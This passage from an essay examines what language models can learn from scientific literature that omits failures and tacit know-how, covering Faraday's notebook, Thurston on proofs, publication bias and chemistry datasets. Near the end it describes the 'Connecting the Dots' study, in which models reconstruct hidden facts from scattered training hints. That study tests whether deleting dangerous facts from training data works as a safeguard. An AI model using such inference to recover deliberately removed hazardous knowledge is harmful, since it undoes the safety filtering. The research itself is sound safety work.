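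Bissell (2013), in *The risks of the replication drive*, wrote that members of her own laboratory often needed months, and sometimes a year, to repeat its earlier experiments, even with the original experimenters there to ask. She advised replicators who got stuck to visit the original laboratory or invite somebody from it. She had a stake in this, since she was defending work like her own against outside checks. Still, her advice closely matches the Glasgow group's experience with Checkhov, and the stirring problem was solved the same way.

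Even complete records can leave out differences that affect the results. *Genetic variability in a frozen batch of MCF-7 cells* describes two laboratories that had cells of a widely used breast cancer line, from the same batch of the same supplier. When one person tested both sets in one laboratory, oestrogen made one set multiply and had no significant effect on the other. Both laboratories could truthfully have reported using the same batch, and the routine identity checks had not caught the difference.

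*A Multi-center Study on the Reproducibility of Drug-Response Assays* shows more clearly how much of the missing detail careful study can recover. Five research centres measured how strongly drugs act on cells, and their results disagreed badly at first even though they shared the same reagents. Agreement improved substantially after one centre looked for sources of error, but results still varied more between centres than they had among three scientists in a single laboratory over two years. The researchers attributed the remaining variation to how people handled the drugs, pipetted and counted cells.

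A model trained on papers starts in a worse position than the replicators because it cannot write to anyone for missing details. But it has read many papers on the same technique, so it can supply a typical value for whatever one of them omits. The cancer project did the same when authors did not help, using the replicating laboratory's standard approach. That may be good enough for a catalogue number or a cell density. It would not have helped Berkeley and Boston, where each laboratory was already stirring in what it took to be the standard way.

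### Medawar's complaint

Peter Medawar, a British biologist who shared the 1960 Nobel Prize in medicine, objected to the story that scientific papers tell about thinking. He made this objection in a BBC talk that Howitt and Wilson (2014), in *Revisiting "Is the scientific paper a fraud?"*, date to 1963. Medawar (1964), in *Is the scientific paper a fraud?*, answered yes to the question in its title. He meant that the form of the paper misrepresents the thought behind the work, not that scientists falsify facts. He had no objection to methods sections, so a longer one would not have satisfied him.

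Medawar went through the standard biological paper section by section. In the results, he argued, the writers present facts as if they had come upon them with empty minds. In the discussion, they pretend to ask for the first time whether the facts mean anything. He traced this pretense to induction, the theory that general truths grow out of unprejudiced observation, and blamed John Stuart Mill for it.

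Medawar gave three reasons for rejecting the inductive theory of science. Nobody observes without bias, because what we notice depends on what we have noticed before. Discovering an idea and testing it are separate acts, which Mill had treated as one. And no logical procedure can lead with certainty from particular statements to a generalisation that contains more information than they do. Medawar preferred the account of William Whewell and Karl Popper, in which a scientist starts with a guess, deduces what would follow from it, and checks. On this view the guess decides which experiments to do and which observations count. A paper that holds its ideas back until the end presents the experiments and observations without the guess that makes them intelligible, so Medawar wanted the discussion printed first.

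Medawar admitted to exaggerating and offered no cases, saying that later speakers would supply the facts. He claimed that the idea comes before the data and that the paper reverses this order. He also thought that hypotheses arise by inspiration, through processes that belong to psychology rather than logic. Printing the discussion first would restore the order, but readers would still not learn where the hypothesis came from.

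### Faraday's diary and Faraday's paper

Anyone with a dated notebook and the paper that came out of it can check the part about order. Michael Faraday left both for his discovery, in 1831, that magnetism can produce an electric current. His laboratory diary, which editors printed in the 1930s, gives this sequence:

1. On 29 August he had a soft-iron ring, six inches across, with separate coils of wire on its two halves. He led the wire from one coil over a magnetic needle three feet away and connected the other coil to a battery. The needle swung and settled back. It swung again when he disconnected the battery.
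2. The next day he wondered whether these brief effects might explain a puzzle of François Arago's, in which a spinning copper disc drags a magnetic needle round with it.
3. On 24 September he put an iron cylinder wound with wire between bar magnets and got a current with no battery at all.
4. At the beginning of October he took the iron away. With two coils of 203 feet each on a block of wood, and a battery ten times as large, the needle barely moved.
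5. On 17 October he pushed a bar magnet into a hollow coil and produced a current.
6. On 28 October he turned a copper disc between the poles of a very large magnet and drew a steady current from it.

The paper Faraday read to the Royal Society on 24 November opens with the coils on wood. He first reports an arrangement in which a small battery had no effect, then the 203-foot coils, which had a slight effect. The iron ring appears only in the next part, followed by the magnets and finally Arago's disc. This order suits a reader, who sees one current produce another before iron complicates matters, but Faraday worked in a different order. He saw the iron ring's strong effect first, so he knew to look for a momentary kick of the needle. Someone who had begun with the wooden coils and a small battery would have seen nothing and might well have stopped.

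So Medawar is right about the order here, though "fraud" would be a silly word for it. Faraday reported dimensions in detail and included a trial that failed. His account of the wooden coils also mentions in passing "the results which I had by this time obtained with magnets", from which a careful reader could work out that the sections are out of order.

The diary is much less useful for finding out where the idea came from. The entry for 29 August begins with the ring already made, and Faraday doesn't say why he wanted a ring or why he put two coils on it. Historians have pointed to the powerful new electromagnets of the time and to his own experiments on vibration earlier that year, but he left no entry that settles it. A notebook records what somebody did and sometimes what they made of it, and Faraday had the idea before he had anything of that kind to record.

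### Proofs and what mathematicians tell each other

William Thurston, an American geometer who won the Fields Medal in 1982, thought that written proofs convey mathematics badly, even though a proof is supposed to contain everything a reader needs to check it. In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), he wrote that someone who proves a significant theorem can often explain the proof to a colleague in the same subfield in minutes. Explaining it to a group from the subfield takes an hour's talk. The paper runs to 15 or 20 pages, and the same people need hours or perhaps days to understand it.

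Although the paper is the most complete version, Thurston explains that an idea can be easier to get across in person. Two people in a room draw pictures, wave their hands, make sound effects and interrupt each other, so they can spend their time on whatever is unclear. A writer has to translate the idea into symbols and logic, and the reader has to translate it back. When Thurston read papers in a field he knew well, he looked for the thoughts between the lines. Once he had the idea, it often seemed easier to write out the formal part himself than to decipher it.

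His example is the derivative. A textbook defines it as

$$f'(x)=\lim_{\Delta x\to 0}\frac{f(x+\Delta x)-f(x)}{\Delta x}$$

A mathematician may think of a derivative as the slope of a tangent, a speed, the best straight-line approximation to a curve near a point, or what the curve looks like under a stronger and stronger microscope. Thurston remembered learning these as separate ideas and spending time reconciling them. The differences between them start to disappear when mathematicians translate them into precise definitions, although those differences are much of what a working mathematician uses.

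As a graduate student he had been surprised to find that many accepted results had no known written source, and that specialists generally knew some published theorems to be false. If you doubted something, you asked around. He wrote that the community held the knowledge and that "the written documents were not really primary". Published errors are a problem for anyone who learns only from the library, because the corrections may exist only in conversation.

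Thurston also observed that a group of mathematicians in contact with each other can maintain a way of thinking for years even though their papers don't reflect it. In his account, newcomers take what they read more literally, so the formal machinery, which is easier to write down, gradually replaces the informal ways of thinking. Young mathematicians slow this down by continually rediscovering the insights for themselves. It also helps when somebody invents a good name, such as "group" or "manifold", that conveys an insight in a word, though this happens only occasionally.

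His own career allows a rough comparison. In his first subject, the theory of foliations, he published in the conventional style. The papers assumed a background that few readers shared, and within a couple of years people were leaving the field. He blamed this partly on the papers and partly on having left other people few theorems to prove. In his next subject, the geometry of three-dimensional spaces, he wrote informal notes that tried to convey how he thought, and eventually mailed them to about 1,200 people. Seminars around the world worked through them. The usual response was that the notes were beautiful and that the seminar had just spent three weeks on the details of one section. Text can evidently convey much of a way of thinking, at least to groups of trained people who can talk it over.

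Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, whose article had provoked Thurston's, agreed in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* that the formal language of papers suits human needs poorly. But they thought that a mathematician of Thurston's extraordinary power should be very careful about extrapolating from his own experience, and that his analysis might apply better to the other sciences, which have weaker tools for establishing what is reliable. Thurston had already limited his claim. He worked in geometric areas, where it is hard to write a document that reflects how people think, and he had the impression that in some algebraic fields the documents come much closer to conveying the life of the subject. Neither side measured any of this, but if Thurston was right, a reader should get more out of the literature in those algebraic fields than in geometry.

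### Where people did write it down

Scientists write many things besides papers, and some of them show the work in progress. In September 1831, between his experiments with the ring and with magnets, Faraday wrote to a friend that he thought he had hold of a good thing but that "it may be a weed instead of a fish". Most research is done in this state of uncertainty, but papers leave it out.

Letters and diaries survive mainly for the famous. Everyday discussion of how work is done has moved to the web, and it can cover exactly what papers leave out. In *Primary cultures of breast carcinoma for FACS* (2007), a thread on a bench scientists' forum, somebody asks how to separate lumps of breast tumour into single cells for sorting, and whether digesting the tissue with enzymes is quick and effective. The same step later delayed Berkeley and Boston by a year.

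Laboratories also publish their internal instructions. Galloway Lab's *Koch Flow Core FACS Training*, from a group at MIT, describes how new members get access to the cell sorters. They need a consultation, a session on starting up the machine, two hours of training with their own samples and a supervised hour of sorting, which add up to about five hours of instruction over a few weeks. The page is useful, but it mostly lists these appointments and leaves out what the trainer says and shows during them.

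A video can record more of the work than a written paper. The founder of *JoVE*, a journal of filmed laboratory methods, said in the discussion on The Scholarly Kitchen that by 2014 it was publishing 70 video articles a month and had 650 subscribing universities and colleges. Crotty asked him whether a film would have included something as dull as stirring. The founder pointed to a separate library of films on basic procedures, but that would help only if everybody followed the same one. The cancer replication project's protocols, reviewers' objections, failed pilots and modified timetables are all open to read. Such a full account takes a long time to produce, and each paper took 197 weeks on average to get through the process.

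The record is much richer where the work itself is done by typing. Programmers keep version histories, which store each saved change to a program, usually with a note on its purpose, and they argue about bugs in public. Preprint servers keep the earlier drafts of papers. In 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers invited anyone interested to attack an open problem in the comments on his blog. In a little over five weeks, 27 people wrote about 800 comments, totaling about 170,000 words and including the ideas that went nowhere, and they produced a proof. Thurston's remark that mathematics exists only in a living community that spreads understanding, which *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019) repeats, also comes from a public record. He made it in an answer on MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for research mathematicians.

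How much of all this gets into a language model is hard to estimate, because the companies behind the leading models don't publish lists of their training data. The Pile, a collection that the research group EleutherAI released with an inventory in 2020, gives a rough idea. By size, papers from two large open archives made up about 18% of it. Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites on subjects including programming and mathematics, made up about 4%. Computer code made up about 12%, but as finished files without their histories. Those shares are a poor guide to the training data of 2026, and process writing also appears unlabelled among ordinary web pages, so its share could be higher than 4%. Theses, which have space for the dead ends that journals cut, may be included too, but laboratory notebooks mostly aren't on the web.

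Whatever the total, it is uneven across kinds of work. A model can read thousands of people debugging programs and a fair number puzzling over mathematics, but far fewer breaking up tissue. Working records are also seldom linked to published ones. A reader can't trace the forum thread on breast tumours to a paper, or the papers on sorted breast cells to a thread. Faraday is one of the few scientists whose working record readers can compare with the published one to see how the first became the second.

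## What do models learn when failed attempts are missing from the record?

Faraday's paper on induction includes a failed trial because the failure helped to explain the trials that worked. Most failed projects, however, never lead to a paper. This selection of successes over failures is called the publication filter. It makes it hard to know which methods were worth trying, a separate problem from the missing details that make a published method hard to repeat.

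### How strong is the filter?

Measuring the filter requires a list of everything that scientists attempted, which journals don't keep. *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) used the archive of a programme that had such a list, Time-sharing Experiments in the Social Sciences (TESS). TESS, which the US National Science Foundation sponsors, runs experiments inside surveys of representative samples of Americans. Its reviewers have accepted about 23% of proposals since 2010. It also requires samples large enough to detect the expected effect, so null results are rarely due simply to too few participants.

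Franco and colleagues traced 221 studies from 2002 to 2012 by searching for manuscripts and writing to researchers who seemed to have published nothing. They then sorted the studies by whether the data supported the researchers' hypotheses.

| Result | Never written up | Written up, unpublished | Published | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (all or most hypotheses supported) | 4 | 31 | 56 | 91 |
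| Mixed | 10 | 32 | 40 | 82 |
| Null (all or most not supported) | 31 | 7 | 10 | 48 |

About 62% of the strong results were published in a journal, compared with 21% of the null ones. Editors contributed little to this gap, because papers had a similar chance of publication whether they reported null results (59%) or strong ones (64%). Most of the gap arose earlier, because researchers never wrote up 65% of the null results.

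Twenty-six researchers explained by email why they had dropped a null result. Fifteen thought no journal would take it, and nine had moved on to other work. The other two later published papers supporting their original hypotheses, using smaller samples of people who were easy to recruit. Someone who reads only those two papers misses the stronger evidence against those hypotheses.

The percentages come from survey experiments, so they may not carry over to chemistry or biology. Franco and colleagues think the bias is probably at least as strong elsewhere in social science, because the researchers they studied had won competitive grants and so had more reason than most to publish.

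Fanelli's *Negative results are disappearing from most disciplines and countries* examined more than 4,600 papers from 1990 to 2007 that said they had "tested" a hypothesis. According to Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, after 1999 more than 80% of the papers reported support for the hypothesis, with a peak of 88.6% in 2005. This doesn't prove that scientists hide failures, since they may mostly test ideas they already have good reason to believe. Lee also cites stronger evidence from psychology, where 96% of 152 ordinary papers reported positive results, compared with 44% of 71 Registered Reports, which journals commit to publish whatever the outcome. Researchers may choose that format for their more doubtful ideas, which would explain some of the 52-point gap but probably not all of it.

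### Two routes to one compound

Suppose chemists have tried two routes to the same compound. Route A worked in 30 of 300 attempts, and route B worked in 10 of 12. If they publish a paper on each success and none on the failures, a reader finds 30 papers on A and 10 on B. Route A looks like the standard method, although it works 10% of the time and B works 83% of the time.

Write *n* for the number of attempts at a route and *p* for the chance that an attempt works. The number of papers depends on the two multiplied together:

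$$\frac{\text{papers on A}}{\text{papers on B}}=\frac{n_A\,p_A}{n_B\,p_B}=\frac{300\times 0.10}{12\times 0.83}\approx\frac{30}{10}$$

A language model that learned perfectly from these papers would give route A a probability of 75% after the words "We prepared the compound by". This probability is correct as a prediction about papers, and is misleading only if someone takes it as advice about which route to use.

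More papers that report only successes wouldn't help. With 3,000 papers on A and 1,000 on B, the model would only become more confident in the three-to-one ratio. Thirty successes could come from 30 attempts that all worked, 300 attempts at a 10% success rate, or 3,000 at 1%, and these cases look the same in a record of successes alone. B works more than eight times as well as A, but a reader who assumes that chemists tried both routes equally often will conclude that A works three times as well as B. That estimate is wrong by a factor of 25, the ratio of A's 300 attempts to B's 12.

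But this holds only if no failures are reported. Suppose 2% of them are, perhaps in a thesis or a forum complaint. Route A's 270 failures then produce about five reports, and route B's two failures almost certainly produce none. The reader sees 30 successes and five failures for A, an apparent success rate of 86%, which is still far too high but now lower than B's. A reader who also knew the 2% figure could work back to roughly 270 failures. If experimenters stated how many runs each success took, as Collins suggests, readers wouldn't need to make this estimate. Chemical theory might also help, if it explains why A is unreliable.

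How much the filter matters therefore depends on how many failed attempts people write about anyway. Chemists discuss their failures in public much less than programmers do, so chemistry is a good place to look for the filter's effect.

### The notebooks at Haverford

In 2016, Paul Raccuglia, Alexander Norquist and colleagues at Haverford College published the best-known experiment on using failed reactions as training data. Norquist's laboratory makes crystals called templated vanadium selenites. Chemists can't reliably predict which mixtures will form crystals, so they learn by trying. The group compiled nearly 4,000 reactions from a decade of the laboratory's work, according to Scientific American's *Lab Failures Turn to Gold in Search for New Materials*. They had to transcribe the failed ones from unpublished notes, according to Physics Today's *Machine learning algorithm creates successful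 chemical reactions from failed experiments* (2016).

They trained a program on these records to predict whether a mixture would crystallise, then used it to recommend conditions for organic ingredients that were not in its training data. The chemistry news site ChemistryViews reports that 89% of the recommended reactions succeeded, compared with 78% of those that experienced chemists chose. The program did as well on unfamiliar ingredients as on ones that resembled its training examples.

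These two figures, which advocates of publishing failures often cite, compare a program with people. They show that a program trained on a laboratory's complete records can beat the judgement of the laboratory's experts at this task. They don't show how much of the 11-point advantage came from the failures, because the program also had the successes and precise numbers for every condition, and it didn't forget any of them. Measuring the effect of the failures would require training the same program with and without them.

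A less famous result of the work, reported in the conference abstract *Guiding materials discovery using reaction informatics*, is that leaving out the failed experiments made the models overconfident. If nearly every training example is a success, a program can score almost perfectly by predicting success every time. *Rolling the dice again*, a look back at this research, likewise says that models trained on reactions that nearly all succeed can't predict the conditions for failure.

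### Popular reactions and reliable ones

Chemists leave failed attempts out of the literature, and they never try most of the options open to them. *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis* (Jia, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) examines how chemists choose amines, the nitrogen-containing molecules that shape certain crystals. A public database held 5,010 such crystal structures made with 415 amines, but 70 of those amines accounted for 79% of the structures.

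The group tested whether the popular amines worked better, which would justify chemists' preference for them. They took 55 amines that suppliers sell at similar prices, of which 27 were popular and 28 were rare or absent from the database. They planned ten reactions with each, choosing the acidity and the amount of amine at random within reasonable limits, and ran 548 in all. At least one reaction gave a good crystal for 17 of the 27 popular amines and 21 of the 28 others, a difference that could easily be chance. Chemists apparently chose the popular amines because others had used them before. The laboratory's own notebooks recorded 557 reactions that three students had run over three years, nearly all at the acidity given in the literature.

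The group then trained one set of models on 467 reactions that people had chosen and another on 370 random ones, using the same 37 amines in both. They tested the models on 110 new reactions with 11 new amines. The best model trained on people's choices was right 69% of the time, and the best one trained on random reactions was right 79% of the time. Since only 41 of the 110 reactions gave good crystals, a model that always predicted failure would have scored 63%. The model trained on random reactions also identified 85% of the successes, compared with 46% for the model trained on people's choices.

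Both training sets included failures, so missing failures can't explain the gap. Jia and colleagues attribute it to the random reactions' wider spread of conditions. The test reactions were random too, which favoured the model trained on random ones, but the group also ran 100 more reactions on which the models had disagreed. For two amines, each model predicted successes that the other had missed, and the model trained on people's choices did slightly better, with 16 successes out of 20 against 12. For six other amines, only the model trained on random reactions predicted successes that the other had missed, and at least one prediction worked for every amine. Chemists' habits had mainly made the model trained on their choices too likely to predict failure under unfamiliar conditions.

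So a model trained on a notebook that records every failure can still be wrong about what is possible. In the two-route example, complete records would show that route A works 10% of the time, but they would not cover a route C that nobody had tried.

A larger test used the Suzuki–Miyaura coupling, a much more popular reaction that joins two organic fragments and is a standard way to make drug molecules. In *Machine Learning May Sometimes Simply Capture Literature Popularity Trends* (2022), Beker, Roszak and colleagues selected more than 10,000 published examples and trained several kinds of model to predict the best conditions. The models gave no meaningful predictions, even when they only had to choose the solvent and base. Beker and colleagues suggest several causes, including chemists' preferences for particular protocols, the availability of reagents, and a lack of negative data, but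 their result can't distinguish between these.

*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) summarises an attempt by Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues (2022) to separate the effects of different defects in the published chemistry literature. Models trained on 37,000 to 190,000 published reactions of each of four types predicted outcomes with average errors of at least 15%, while models trained on systematically varied experiments had errors of about 5%. The team then introduced the literature's defects into training data one at a time. In one reaction type, almost 45,000 of 75,600 published reactions used the same reagent, and copying that concentration raised the prediction error by about 30%. Copying the published mixture of outcomes, with its shortage of failures, cut the correlation between predictions and results from 0.78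 to 0.49, and the damage was worse when there was less training data.

This experiment gives the clearest evidence here that missing failures are harmful in themselves. The two effects are on different scales, so we can't tell from them which defect is worse. Still, the repair took only a few thousand varied examples, which improved predictions substantially and were more useful than 100,000 or more similar ones.

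### Giving a language model the failures

The Haverford models were small programs that sorted reactions into classes. In *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction*, Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues (2025) used a transformer, the kind of network behind chatbots, that reads the ingredients of a reaction as a string of symbols and writes out the product. They first trained it on 396,145 reactions from US patents, nearly all successes.

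They then gave it the narrow problem of predicting where a halogen atom such as bromine attaches to a ring-shaped molecule. The patent model got 52.9% right. To imitate a field where successes are rare, they limited further training to 22 correct reactions and 748 incorrect ones. Ordinary further training, which can use only the correct reactions, reached 54.9%, which they count as no improvement. Reinforcement learning, with a second program that had learned to tell correct reactions from incorrect ones, reached 58.6%.

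With 220 correct reactions instead of 22, the order reversed. Ordinary training reached 68.5%, while reinforcement learning with the same 748 incorrect reactions reached 63.2%. The extra 198 successes raised ordinary training's score by nearly 14 points, whereas the 748 failures had added less than four. That makes sense, because a correct example gives the answer, while an incorrect one rules out a single wrong answer. Chemists should find more successes if they can, but failures are useful when they can't.

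Toniato and colleagues created the failures in this test artificially, by moving the halogen in a known product to a wrong position. Such failures are unusually informative because each differs from the right answer in only one respect and can't be the result of a chemist's mistake. With real screening data, where a reaction counted as a failure if its yield was 1% or less, reinforcement learning scored slightly higher on the test set than ordinary training (0.441 against 0.427). The researchers also report that the method is unstable and sensitive to its settings.

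None of these chemistry experiments used a general language model of the kind people now use for research. Such models are trained on patents and papers, but also on theses, forums and textbooks that warn against particular reactions. The experiments tested programs trained only on the filtered data, so they probably overstate the filter's effect on general models.

### Is this what holds AI scientists back?

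Several papers in 2026 nevertheless argue that the filter limits automated research as a whole. Bisht and colleagues make the broadest case. Their argument concerns AI scientists, language models with tools and memory that developers hope will do research on their own. They argue that the training data for these models lack tacit knowledge and knowledge of failures, and that more data of the same kind can't supply either. Their running example is the search for solid materials to replace the liquid in lithium batteries. Several laboratories may have screened a family of materials and set it aside without publishing the result, and a model trained only on published successes might still recommend it. They also argue that such a model can't learn when to abandon a hypothesis.

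The two-route calculation supports the claim about more data of the same kind, as long as that data contains no failures. But Bisht and colleagues reason mostly about published papers, and pretraining includes much else. Their experiment doesn't settle the matter either. They asked 12 models from four companies for new hypotheses and got similar answers, but they take this as a sign of later training on human preferences, not of missing failures. Their best evidence for the value of failures is the work of Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues. Their paper also cites the Haverford comparison with chemists and the small gains reported by Toniato and colleagues, but all three studies tested programs trained on records of chemical reactions, not general language models.

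*Scaling Science* (Ding, 2026) describes the problem much like the calculation above. When laboratories choose which records to keep based on how the experiments turned out, models learn from an "outcome-filtered experimental distribution". Ding, too, uses the figures of 89% and 78% to show the value of negative results, although the figures don't isolate that value.

Lee claims that language models have learned a distorted picture in which most experiments succeed, but acknowledges that nobody has tested this yet. Lee proposes giving models the starting details of 200 to 500 finished clinical trials and asking how likely each was to succeed. If the claim is right, their estimates should be too high for the trials that failed. Clinical trials seem a poor choice because they are one of the few areas where attempts are recorded even when they fail. Public registries list the trials, and writers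 on drug development constantly repeat that about 90% of candidates fail, a figure Lee also gives. A model could do well on the test by having memorized that figure and still badly misjudge experiments in fields without such records, such as research on crystals.

The main reply to all three is that an AI system can find out about failures by trying things instead of reading about them. This reply is very strong for the two routes. Five attempts at each would put B ahead of A more than 99% of the time, so ten experiments would settle a question that no number of success-only papers could. A bias towards popular options wouldn't prevent this, provided the system sometimes tried the others. If it proposed A three times as often as B, it would have about a 94% chance of proposing B at least once in ten suggestions. Options with no published successes, such as the amines missing from the database,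 are harder because a model may hardly ever suggest them. Jia and colleagues' remedy was to list the feasible options and draw some at random.

The reply is weaker when each attempt takes longer. Bisht and colleagues largely concede the point for mathematics, where a program can check a proof or report its errors within seconds. In their battery example, a quantum-mechanical calculation takes hours and gives only a stand-in for stability, and making the material can take months. A laboratory with a hundred options and five attempts per option faces 500 attempts, and it would be very useful to know which ones others had already tried.

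Simulation is cheaper, and Bisht and colleagues themselves recommend it as a source of failures for training. They cite work in which training on simulated physics improved a model's performance on International Physics Olympiad problems, but those problems involve physics that people understand well enough to program. A simulator can produce only failures whose causes someone has built into it. A simulation of tissue breaking up would not have helped the Berkeley and Boston labs discover the effect of stirring unless its makers already knew that stirring mattered. Simulators also make mistakes. Ding notes that a substantial share of the designed proteins that passed screening with AlphaFold3, a program that predicts protein structures, turned out to be false positives.

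Failures from real experiments can be hard to interpret too. Ding gives the example of an altered antibody that shows no sign of binding to its target. It may bind weakly, or the cells may have made too little of it, and it's often impossible to know which from the record alone. Lee would separate failures of method, sound experiments with negative results, and cases where nobody can tell the two apart. The cancer replication project's abandoned experiments mostly belong in the last group, and adding thousands like them to a training set might teach a model very little about biology.

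Lee wants journals to publish failed attempts. The emails that Franco and colleagues collected suggest that this would work only in part. It would help the fifteen researchers who expected rejection, but not the nine who had lost interest, since somebody still has to write the paper. Two other proposals avoid that step. Ding wants automated laboratories to log every trial and its conditions as they run it, whether or not it works. Bisht and colleagues want AI systems to register each hypothesis in a public database before testing it, which a program can do automatically. That register would supply the number of attempts, which is missing from the two-route example, even if nobody wrote up the failures.

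## Can a model infer reasoning that was never written down?

Logs and registers would help with future research. For work scientists have already published, a model has only the finished text, so it would have to infer any reasoning the writers left out.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has given a reason to expect that a model can infer unwritten reasoning. He sees text as a shadow of the processes that caused it, so he thinks learning to predict text amounts to learning to predict those processes. If he is right, a model that predicts papers well enough should have to learn something about the work behind them.

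### Predicting a writer and imitating one

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, developed the idea in 2023 to answer people who thought a model trained on human writing could never become more capable than the humans who wrote it. Pretraining rewards a model for giving a high probability to what the writer actually wrote. This is harder than imitating the writer, which only requires producing something the writer might plausibly have written.

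Predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. A web page might give the product of two large prime numbers, followed by the primes. The writer chose the primes and multiplied them, but a model that reads the product first would have to factor it, which nobody can do in practice for large enough numbers. Scientists writing a results section copy down what the instruments showed, but a model that has read only the introduction and methods would have to predict how the experiment came out. People also make mistakes without trying, but predicting a particular person's mistake requires knowing that person well.

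Other AI researchers accepted Yudkowsky's conclusion that nothing in the task limits a model to human ability, but they objected to some of his reasoning, in particular his claim that the model's task is harder than being a human. They argued that we can infer little from what training rewards about what a system with limited resources will learn. People would gain a lot by predicting lottery numbers, and nobody learns to do it. One critic imagined a game of rock paper scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, encrypted in an unbreakable code. Perfect play would require breaking the code, but a program that can't break it still wins a third of its games by playing at random.

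Results sections work much like this game. Suppose 85% of papers report support for their hypothesis, in line with Fanelli's figures, and a model has to predict the word that gives the verdict. If it treats "supported" and "not supported" as equally likely, its average penalty is ln 2, or about 0.69. If it has learned only the 85% rate, its average penalty is about 0.42, a reduction of well over a third without learning any biology. Understanding the experiment could reduce the penalty more, but the model would have to learn a great deal for a small further gain on one word.

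The critics' other objection is that a model can match people's output without matching the process behind it. If someone makes the same error every time, the easiest way to predict it may be to copy the steps that lead to it, but predicting a random slip is rarely worth the effort. Yudkowsky agreed, and thought it would be surprising if models came to think as people do, since their task is different. So both sides give reasons to doubt that good prediction alone would reproduce how scientists work.

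One of the critics suggested testing how much of a model's ability comes from copying human thought by asking it to predict how a news story will turn out, first directly and then by writing out a person's step-by-step thinking about the story. If the second method gives better answers, the model has learned useful steps from people and reaches its conclusions for some of the same reasons they do. The critic expected this to matter for most useful work. But a model can directly copy only the steps that people wrote down, and its training text includes plenty of worked algebra but very little of what a physicist thinks while greasing a thread.

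### What the training penalty can't distinguish

The limit on what a model can infer follows from the earlier sum over histories. With *x* for the text and *z* for the unwritten reasoning, it reads:

$$p(x)=\sum_z p(z)\,p(x\mid z)$$

If the model gives each text a probability *q(x)*, its average penalty is

$$-\sum_x p(x)\ln q(x)=H+\sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

*H* is the penalty that remains even for a perfect model, because writers are partly unpredictable. The last term is zero when *q* and *p* agree on every text and positive otherwise. The reasoning *z* does not appear in this equation, so two different accounts of the reasoning get the same penalty if they add up to the same *p(x)*.

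Suppose that 70% of discoveries begin with a hunch and 30% with an accident, and that scientists write up both in exactly the same way. A model that had these shares reversed would predict papers equally well, so training it on more papers would not correct the error. The example of the two routes to one compound has the same problem.

Suppose that 30% of papers began with an accident and the rest with a hunch, and that the word "surprisingly" appears in 10% of the first group and 2% of the second. It then appears in 4.4% of all papers. If the shares were reversed, it would appear in 7.6%, so training would push a model away from the reversed shares. But the frequency would also be 4.4% if every discovery were an accident and 4.4% of papers used the word. One observed frequency can't determine three unknowns (the share of accidents and the two rates).

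A reader can infer more from several clues than from one. If papers contain three such clues, each present or absent, there are eight possible combinations. Their frequencies must add up to one, so seven of them are independent. There are also seven unknowns: the share of papers that began with an accident, and the rate of each clue among papers that did and papers that didn't. If the clues are independent within each group and their rates differ between groups, a reader with enough papers can usually solve for all seven. The reader then knows that there are two kinds of paper and how common each is, but not which kind began with an accident. Learning that requires some text in which a scientist admits to an accident, as Geim did in his Nobel lecture.

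Let *k* be some piece of unwritten knowledge. If *p(x|k) = p(x)* for every text *x* and every possible *k*, then Bayes' rule gives *p(k|x) = p(k)*, so reading doesn't change the reader's beliefs about *k*. No model, however large, can learn such knowledge from any amount of text. If *k* does change the probability of some texts, a model can in principle learn it, given enough text and the ability to use it.

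The cases described earlier fall at different points between these extremes. No sentence in the 2004 graphene paper depends on whether the tape came from a litter bin. The stirring speeds in Berkeley and Boston did leave a trace in the two laboratories' results, which disagreed, but a reader could not have worked out the cause from protocols that matched.

### Lookup or calculation

A multiplication table shows how different processes can produce the same text. Suppose the training text contains all 144 products of two whole numbers from 1 to 12. One model stores the answers, and another has learned long multiplication. A third squares the sum of the two numbers, subtracts the square of their difference and divides by four, which always gives the product.

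| Product | In the training text? | Stored answers | Long multiplication | Squares method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 8 | Yes | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| 12 × 12 | Yes | 144 | 144 | 144 |
| 13 × 17 | No | None | 221 | 221 |

All three models get the same penalty on the training text. Only products outside that text can distinguish the model that stores answers from the other two, and no correct product can distinguish those two from each other.

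Wrong answers can reveal reasoning that was never written down. Someone who multiplies 27 by 6 on paper and forgets to carry the 4 gets 122 instead of 162. A collection of schoolwork full of such errors would be good evidence that the writers worked digit by digit. Researchers' mistakes and abandoned attempts may likewise be among the best evidence of how they think, but papers mostly leave them out.

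The training text does not determine which process a model learns. A model can easily store the 144 answers in a 12-by-12 multiplication table. But there are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, and for a network of limited size, learning to multiply should eventually take less capacity than storing every answer. Large and varied training data therefore makes a model more likely to learn a general method, but it does not make that method likely to be the one people use.

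### Finding facts scattered across documents

In the earlier example of the forty laser groups, a careful reader could notice a pattern that nobody had written down. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether language models can do the same. They wanted to know whether a model could still piece together a dangerous fact from hints in other documents after the fact itself had been deleted from the training data.

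In one experiment, researchers gave five cities, including Paris and Lagos, code names such as "City 50337". They then trained GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that already had good general knowledge of the world, on about 25,000 short examples. Each was about the distance or direction between a coded city and a known city at least 2,000 kilometres away, and none gave the coded city's real name. One distance puts the hidden city somewhere on a circle around the known one. Two distances usually leave two possible points, and a third picks one of them. The distances appeared in separate training documents, and none were in the prompt when the model later answered questions.

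When the researchers asked which city a code name stood for, the ten models they had trained answered correctly 56% of the time on average. The models could also use the answer. In a multiple-choice question about the local food, where the wrong options came from neighbouring countries, they gave the right dish an average probability of 57%. For comparison, the researchers asked the same questions about the other code names, and the same answers came up less often.

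Other tasks used arithmetic and coins. From pairs of inputs and outputs, the models could often write a definition of the hidden function, such as one that divides by three and rounds down, though they struggled with more complicated ones. In the coin task they saw single flips and had to tell a coin that lands heads 80% of the time from one that does so 70% of the time. To separate two rates *a* and *b* with 90% confidence takes roughly

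$$n\approx\left(\frac{1.28\left(\sqrt{a(1-a)}+\sqrt{b(1-b)}\right)}{a-b}\right)^2$$

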